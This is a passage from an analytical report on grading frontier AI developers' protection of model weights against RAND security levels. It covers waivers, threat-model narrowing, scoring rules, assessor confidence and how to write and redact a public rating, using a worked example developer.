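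Stelling and colleagues found that twelve developers' frameworks were often unclear about who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The study scored published commitments, so some companies may do more than they have published.

### Losses that fall on other people

A manufacturer that skips a security measure and has its designs stolen bears most of the loss itself. If an AI developer's model weights are stolen, the theft could also harm people who never agreed to the risk.

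Suppose that finishing an insider threat program costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. If the company would lose $200 million in a theft, the program saves it an expected $4 million a year, so waiving the program makes financial sense.

Now suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that the stolen model contributes to a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. In a passage that thezvi quotes from the August report, Anthropic suggests that a 1 percent yearly chance of such an event could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies tens of trillions for the event itself. At $20 trillion, the expected harm to others from one theft is $2 billion. The program's yearly benefit to everyone is then:

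0.02 × ($0.2 billion + $2 billion) = $44 million

That is almost nine times the cost. For society, the program would be worth its price even if the chance of disaster after a theft were only one in 400,000. All the inputs are invented except the disaster's rough scale, but the company and the public can reach opposite answers over a wide range of values.

Companies in other industries also impose risks on outsiders, as when a retailer loses its customers' card numbers. Government officials do too, and NIST tells them to consider the risk to individuals, other organizations and the nation. But unlike a chief executive who signs a waiver, an authorizing official does not profit from accepting a risk and works for a government that answers to the public.

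Legal liability could make a developer take into account some of the harm it might cause others. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that complying with a federal safety regime should not by itself protect developers from liability under state law. But no company could pay for a disaster that costs trillions, so with liability alone, other people would bear most of the loss.

### What only the developer knows

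The best argument for letting developers sign their own waivers is that outsiders cannot see how much a control disrupts the developer's work. According to Rosen, stronger security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply-chain controls and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow research. An official who has never worked in a lab might require a measure that stops useful safety work but barely hinders a thief.

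But the developer can put its cost estimate in the waiver request, as staff do when they prepare a decision for an authorizing official. Somebody else can then decide whether the risk to the public is acceptable. There are three main proposals for involving others:

- **Board approval.** This is quick and keeps secrets inside the company, but directors usually have a duty to shareholders as well. An internal audit team would help them check what executives tell them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, recommend that such a team report directly to the board. They find that audits of decision rights and overrides cost less and stay valid longer than tests of the models themselves. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must already assign someone to give the board this kind of assurance.
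- **Notice to government.** Officials may have classified information about who is trying to steal the weights, which could change the decision. Notice alone does not let them refuse. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs should "be required to do a lot more".
- **Outside sign-off.** This is the only one of the three that gives the decision to someone without a stake in the company. It is also the slowest, and a reviewer who would take the blame for a theft but pay nothing for delays may refuse too often.

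Outsiders can already review sensitive material. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a version of part of Anthropic's February report that included five passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, but it could only comment and had no power to block anything. Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a report covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions hide important information. The trust can request a review at other times, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report.

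It seems reasonable for the approval a waiver needs to depend on the risk it creates. If a waiver would leave a route to the weights without a strong control, someone outside the company should have to approve it. The board could approve lesser waivers, with notice to the government. A developer could then waive a honeypot requirement, for example, without waiting months for an outside decision.

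Every waiver also needs an end date, because an exemption can last a long time when nobody is required to review it. For example, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran traffic from its human-feedback vendors without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that exempted this traffic also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have caught. The exemption affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. It did not involve weights, and a later review of the saved transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse.

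### An accepted risk leaves the control unmet

A developer may have good reason to accept a risk and keep operating, but an assessor should still mark the control unmet. SL3 is defined by whether attempts to steal the weights are likely to fail, and accepting the risk doesn't make theft any harder.

Suppose the example developer waives its insider threat program. These are its scores if the assessor leaves the control unmet, drops it from the list or counts it as met:

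| Treatment of the waived control | Plain count | Score with 5, 3 and 1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet | 9 of 12 (75.0 percent) | 31 of 42 (73.8 percent) |
| Dropped from the list | 9 of 11 (81.8 percent) | 31 of 37 (83.8 percent) |
| Counted as met | 10 of 12 (83.3 percent) | 36 of 42 (85.7 percent) |

With an 80 percent threshold, either of the last two treatments would raise the developer from SL2 to SL3 without any change in its security. If waived items counted as met, the developer could also waive its other two gaps and score 100 percent.

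The rule is harder to defend when the developer cannot legally comply, for example if a country restricts how often an employer can screen its staff. The control should still be marked unmet, even though this seems unfair, because a criminal gang can bribe an employee whom the law protects from screening. The developer can propose a substitute, and the assessor can record that the law prevented the listed control.

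An assessor can drop a control after confirming that it does not apply. For example, a developer with no on-premises customers has no customer sites to inspect. A waiver is different because it concerns something that exists and that the developer has chosen not to protect in the listed way.

Counting a waived control as unmet can seem harsh when the control is minor. If SL3 required every control, a developer that waived honeypots would miss the level, even though the waiver may be sensible. A short must-pass list with some tolerance for other gaps already solves this problem. Counting waived controls as met would solve it too, but would also let a developer waive its restricted interfaces and still pass.

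### When a control drops off the list

A developer can get the benefit of a waiver without signing one by narrowing its threat model, the list of attackers it is trying to stop. If the example developer excluded insiders, it could say that the insider threat program no longer applied. It could argue the same about the restricted interfaces, since their main purpose is to stop authorized users from copying the weights. It would then meet nine of ten controls, or 90 percent, and earn 31 of 32 available points, or 97 percent.

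A waived control stays in the assessor's record, with a reason and a name. If the developer instead changes its threat model so that the control is no longer required, the assessor has no unmet control to record, and there is no end date to prompt anyone to reconsider. Anthropic published its May 2025 change and the reasons for it, so outsiders could disagree. But a reader who saw only that a developer met its own standard would have no reason to look for such a change.

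A developer can legitimately narrow the range of threats it defends against. A small company whose model is no more dangerous than public ones may sensibly ignore foreign intelligence services, but it should then aim for a lower security level. A developer that excludes insider threats is not seeking SL3 as RAND defines it.

An assessor can prevent the problem by taking the list of attackers from RAND's definition instead of from the developer. If the developer's policy excludes some of those attackers, the assessor should treat the exclusion as a waiver of every control it would remove. The example developer would then have two waived controls and a score of 75 percent, and someone would have to sign for both waivers.

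### The example developer waives its insider program

The example developer wants to waive the two missing parts of its program, the six-monthly screening and the warnings about consequences. The warnings take too little effort to be worth waiving. The request should cover only the screening, and the record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Waived | Screening people with access to the weights every six months |
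| Developer's reason | Researchers object, and the company fears losing several of them |
| Exposure | A researcher who has come under pressure since being hired may go unnoticed |
| Conditions | No more than five people can copy the weights; background checks and reporting training continue |
| Approval | Chief executive and board, plus an outside reviewer while the research interfaces are unrestricted |
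| Notice | The government body responsible for AI security |
| End date | Twelve months, or sooner if the developer trains a more capable model |
| Mark | Unmet |

The outside reviewer should probably refuse this request for now. Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights reduces the danger, but any of the remaining five could still steal them. If the developer cannot screen five people twice a year, the reviewer might reasonably ask whether all five need the access.

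The reviewer could accept the waiver once the developer restricts the research interfaces, because a dishonest researcher would then face two strong controls. With the waiver accepted, the developer would meet ten of its twelve controls, or 83 percent.

The developer reaches SL3 under the rule with three must-pass controls and an 80 percent threshold, whether or not anyone signed a waiver. If the commissioner had made the insider program a must-pass control, the developer would stay at SL2 no matter who approved the waiver.

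## Stating the result

Once an assessor has marked the controls and dealt with substitutes, plans and waivers, someone has to write down the result. Many readers will see only one line of it, and recent statements about AI companies show how much one line can leave out.

### "At or just below" SL3

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below RAND's SL3. Reuters' account, carried by Daily Sabah, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it.

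Reuters did not name the assessors. The only lead is *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a little-known Pakistani technology site. Faisal writes that Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterized the assessments and said RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. Neither Reuters nor Faisal describes the scoring rule or the evidence.

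The companies' replies, as reported in Newsit's Greek news report *OpenAI και Anthropic*, don't settle the matter either, because neither company gave a level of its own. OpenAI said that the security of its models is a core priority and that it has several layers of protection, in which it also uses AI. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more to counter advanced state attackers.

"At or just below" could mean that one company is at SL3 and the other is not, that two assessments disagreed, or that the assessors were unsure. Even if a reader knew which was meant, four questions would remain.

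How much a gap matters depends on which list the developer was graded against. RAND published its 262-control list for SL3 on August 25, 2026, 101 days before the newspaper report, and designed it to be implemented over six to twelve months. A developer that started that day would probably still have had gaps in December. Gaps against the 2024 list, which has been public for more than two years, would be more worrying.

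A useful result lists the systems assessed, because an assessor who looked only at the servers behind a public API might find SL3 protections there and miss a research cluster where staff can copy the weights.

**Which rule?** If SL3 requires every control, "just below SL3" is SL2, whether the company lacks one control or ten.

Anthropic's standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, whom RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. An assessor who accepted that exception might place the company at SL3, while one who used RAND's definition would place it lower. This difference alone could produce a rating of "at or just below" SL3, though there is no public evidence that it did.

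Brianna Rosen's remark that the two companies are "not even fully" at SL3 is more definite, because under a strict rule a single confirmed gap would make it true. But that gap could be anything from a missing honeypot to a missing insider threat program. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, more generously calls the security of frontier AI companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It also describes an April 2026 incident in which a contractor's access reportedly let unauthorized people use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The incident doesn't disprove the rating, because using a model is not the same as copying its weights, but it does raise a question about suppliers, whose security RAND includes in SL3.

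All three descriptions would fit the example developer, whose researchers can copy the full weights.

### Google's "generally aligned" and "2+"

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended controls "generally aligned" with particular RAND levels, and explained that this referred to the goals and principles behind the levels, not the measures RAND lists. This is a fair reading of RAND, which defines each level by its goal and says its benchmarks are not a standard. But it gives an outside assessor no specific measures to grade. To check the claim, the assessor would have to show that the relevant attackers would probably fail, for instance by commissioning simulated attacks on every route to the weights.

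Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. An analysis of it, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes a new standard for misuse risks called Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

Those are roughly the attackers that separate SL3 from SL2, so "2+" could mean anything from SL2 with a few additions to almost all of SL3. The example developer could call itself 2+, and so could a company that met SL2 and whose only addition was training staff to report suspicious behavior. The analysis also notes that Google's framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability, so Google would decide how much the plus sign requires.

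Developers have a legal reason to prefer loose wording. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised every item on RAND's SL3 list might risk a fine over one missing item, while a violation would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only general alignment. A separate assessment report reduces this problem because it describes the company's security on a certain date without making promises about the future.

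Other published ratings are easy to mistake for security levels. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives companies letter grades for their safety practices in general, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Stelling and colleagues scored the published documents of twelve developers, giving Anthropic the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. Anthropic's 34 percent therefore can't be compared with a rating near level 3 of 5.

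### How sure the assessor is

One assessor might spend months inside a company and become nearly certain that it meets SL2. Another might read a second company's policies and conclude that it probably meets SL3. If both assessors report only the level, the second company looks safer, although the evidence for its level is much weaker. A regulator who required SL3 would not yet have a good reason to accept the second company.

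In January 2026, researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for outside audits of frontier AI developers. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how strong the developer's security is. The researchers want every frontier developer to reach at least AAL-1, and the few leading ones to aim for AAL-2 soon. The higher levels still need technical groundwork. They also want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information and to examine the whole organization, including its information security and its internal use of models.

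An assessor could report both scales together, as in "SL2, assessed at AAL-2". The numbers look alike but measure different things, so nobody should add or average them. SL3 assessed at AAL-1, for example, is not simply better or worse than SL2 assessed at AAL-2.

It is also easier to be confident that a developer fails a level than that it passes. One confirmed gap in a must-pass control is enough to show that a developer is not at SL3, while showing that it is at SL3 takes evidence on every required control. Sometimes the gap is public, as when a developer announces that its protections do not cover insiders. If RAND did assess Anthropic from outside, as Faisal reports, it could have had good grounds for "below SL3" but would have had much weaker grounds for "at SL3".

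An assessor's confidence in a pass also falls as the number of required controls grows. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a developer meets each of three must-pass controls. If the doubts are independent, the chance that it meets all three is:

0.9³ ≈ 73 percent

If an assessor is 90 percent sure that each of twelve required controls is met, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all twelve are met is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. An assessor who wants to be 90 percent sure of all twelve needs to be about 99 percent sure of each. Doubts about related controls usually go together, so the real chance is higher. Even so, an assessor should not report the confidence of a typical mark as the confidence in the overall result.

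Employee-level access would help evaluators grade a developer. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that on November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed rules that would give evaluators the same kind of access as a company's employees. Anthropic already works with such evaluators. An evaluator with a researcher's account could try to copy the weights, which would be better evidence on restricted interfaces than any policy document.

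The same InfoCom report shows why a rating needs a date. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, partly to strengthen the protection of its model weights. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. If the work succeeds, a rating from November will understate the company's security in January. The new model may also be more valuable to thieves, so a level that was adequate for the old one may be too low.

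### A report form

A useful report begins with the highest level the developer fully meets, because people are most likely to quote that line alone. A developer fully meets a level when it meets every control at that level and below, either as written or through an accepted substitute. The report then gives progress toward the next level as a count of controls, not a percentage.

The report should then list every control that the developer does not meet as written, with one of four labels:

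- **Substituted:** the assessor has tested and accepted a replacement, so the control counts as met.
- **Planned:** the developer has a dated plan, and the control counts as unmet until an outsider has checked the work.
- **Waived:** a named person has accepted the risk until a stated date, and the control counts as unmet.
- **Open:** the developer has none of these.

A planned control becomes open if the developer misses the final date, and a waived one becomes open when the waiver ends. The labels let a reader tell a gap that is due to close in May from one that the developer means to keep.

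Suppose the assessor finished reviewing the example developer on December 1, 2026. The developer has a 180-day plan for its research interfaces and has already cut the number of people who can copy the weights to five. An outside reviewer has refused to waive the six-monthly screening, and nobody has yet tested the equipment the developer offers in place of monthly sweeps.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
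| Highest level fully met | SL2 |
| Progress toward SL3 | 9 of 12 assessed controls met; at least 28 other SL3 items not assessed |
| Profile by category of attack (SL3 controls met) | Unauthorized code 2 of 2; stolen credentials 2 of 3; undermining access control 1 of 1; bypassing the security system 1 of 2; AI-specific attacks 1 of 1; isolated networks and intercepted signals 0 of 1; physical intrusion 1 of 2; suppliers 1 of 1; human intelligence 1 of 3 |
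| Restricted interfaces | Planned: due May 30, 2027; five researchers can copy the weights until then |
| Insider threat program | Open: no repeated screening and no warnings about consequences |
| Sweeps for unauthorized devices | Open: quarterly; proposed substitute not yet tested |
| Control list | Appendix to RAND's 2024 report, with determination statements that the commissioner fixed in advance |
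| Scope | All five environments that hold the weights |
| Confidence | High that the developer is below SL3, because the assessor watched a researcher open the full weights; medium that it meets SL2, because the assessor tested only some of the 66 items and relied on documents for the rest |
| Date and expiry | December 1, 2026; expires December 1, 2027, or sooner if the developer adds an environment, changes how staff reach the weights or confirms a breach |

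Closing all three gaps would not be enough to show that the developer meets SL3, because the assessor judged only twelve controls and someone would have to assess the remaining items first. The entry on progress is included because readers would otherwise be likely to miss this.

The confidence entry has two parts because the evidence for the two findings differs. The assessor observed the SL3 failure directly, but there could still be an undetected mistake among the SL1 and SL2 items. A commissioner who cares mainly about SL2 should pay for more testing of those items.

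The assessor should also attach to the full report the sorting of controls into RAND's categories, because the profile depends on it.

### One developer under every rule

The example developer gets quite different results under the rules discussed so far. The weights and practices are the same in every row of this table and only the assessor's choices differ, except in the two rows that assume an accepted substitute for the sweeps.

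| Rule | Result | Assumptions behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Every control required | SL2 | One unmet SL3 control is enough to miss the level |
| Three must-pass controls and an 80 percent threshold | SL2 | Restricted interfaces are on the must-pass list |
| At least half of the controls in every category of attack | SL2 | The assessor's own sorting of controls into categories |
| Plain count | 75 percent | Twelve equal controls; partly met counts as unmet; quarterly sweeps fail |
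| Graded marks | 88.9 percent | Four marks worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1; interface coverage measured by environments, not people |
| 5, 3 and 1 points | 73.8 percent | Point values assigned by judgment; no partial credit |
| 5, 3 and 1 points, with a substitute for the sweeps | 76.2 percent | The monitoring equipment passes its test |
| 5, 3 and 1 points, with the substitute and partial credit | 81.0 percent | As above, and the interface gap costs 3 points instead of 5 |
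| Defense Department arithmetic | 1 out of a possible 12 | Same point values, subtracted from 12; the lowest possible score is −30 |
| Route estimate | 0.190 chance of theft | Three independent routes, each tried once; 20 percent of attempts pass a met control and 60 percent a partly met one; encryption left out |

With an 80 percent threshold, the developer would pass on graded marks and on the 81.0 percent score, but fail on the other three percentages. A developer free to choose its own figure could announce that it is "89 percent of the way to SL3" without any error in its calculation. That figure would mislead readers unless they also learned that the assessor gave two-thirds credit for interfaces that leave out the research environment.

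A reader could also misunderstand the route estimate, because a lower number is better. Beside the percentages, 0.190 looks like a very poor score of 19 percent. The estimate also changes more than any other row when the assessor redraws the map. The two corrected maps gave 0.102 and 0.651. If the estimate is reported at all, it should go in the full report with those alternatives.

The top rows all give the level as SL2, but they differ in how far the developer is from SL3. It is one fix away under the must-pass rule and three fixes away if every control is required. A report that states a level should therefore also name the rule.

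### What to leave out of the public version

The completed form would be useful to a thief because it shows that five researchers can copy the weights, that nobody rescreens these researchers, and that this will last until about May 30. A criminal gang would know whom to bribe and how long it had. The dates of the sweeps, the limits that trigger the anomaly detection, the layout of the storage system and the red team's findings would also help an attacker.

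Whether to publish the profile by category is harder to decide. A score such as "Human intelligence, 1 of 3" gives the public important information about the company, but a gang could also infer from it that bribery is worth trying before hacking. It seems better to keep the profile out of the public version while a must-pass control is unmet, since that is when an attacker gains most from it.

A drawback of secrecy is that it can also protect a company from embarrassment. The researchers already know that they can copy the weights, and a capable state may find out. Hiding the gap mainly hinders outsiders who wouldn't otherwise know which employees to approach. That still helps at SL3, where criminal gangs are among the attackers, but it doesn't justify withholding the overall result. Once the developer has closed a gap and an outsider has checked the fix, the assessor could describe the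 gap publicly.

A public version should state what it omits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the scope of its redactions. METR's review of withheld passages in the February report shows that an outsider can check whether a company's redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion.

For the example developer, a public summary could read:

The developer meets SL2 but not SL3 on RAND's 2024 list. An outside assessor judged only twelve of the SL3 controls and found nine met, one planned and two open, and a level requires every control on the list. The finding covers every environment that holds the model weights. The assessor has high confidence that the developer is below SL3 and medium confidence that it meets SL2. The finding dates from December 1, 2026, and expires after one year, or sooner if the developer's systems change significantly.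 This summary omits the names of the unmet controls, the profile by category of attack and the dates in the developer's plan. The developer's board, the commissioner and the government body responsible for AI security have the full report.

A customer can learn from the summary that the developer has not reached SL3, how the assessor decided, and when to ask again, even though it does not mention bribery, researchers or May 30.
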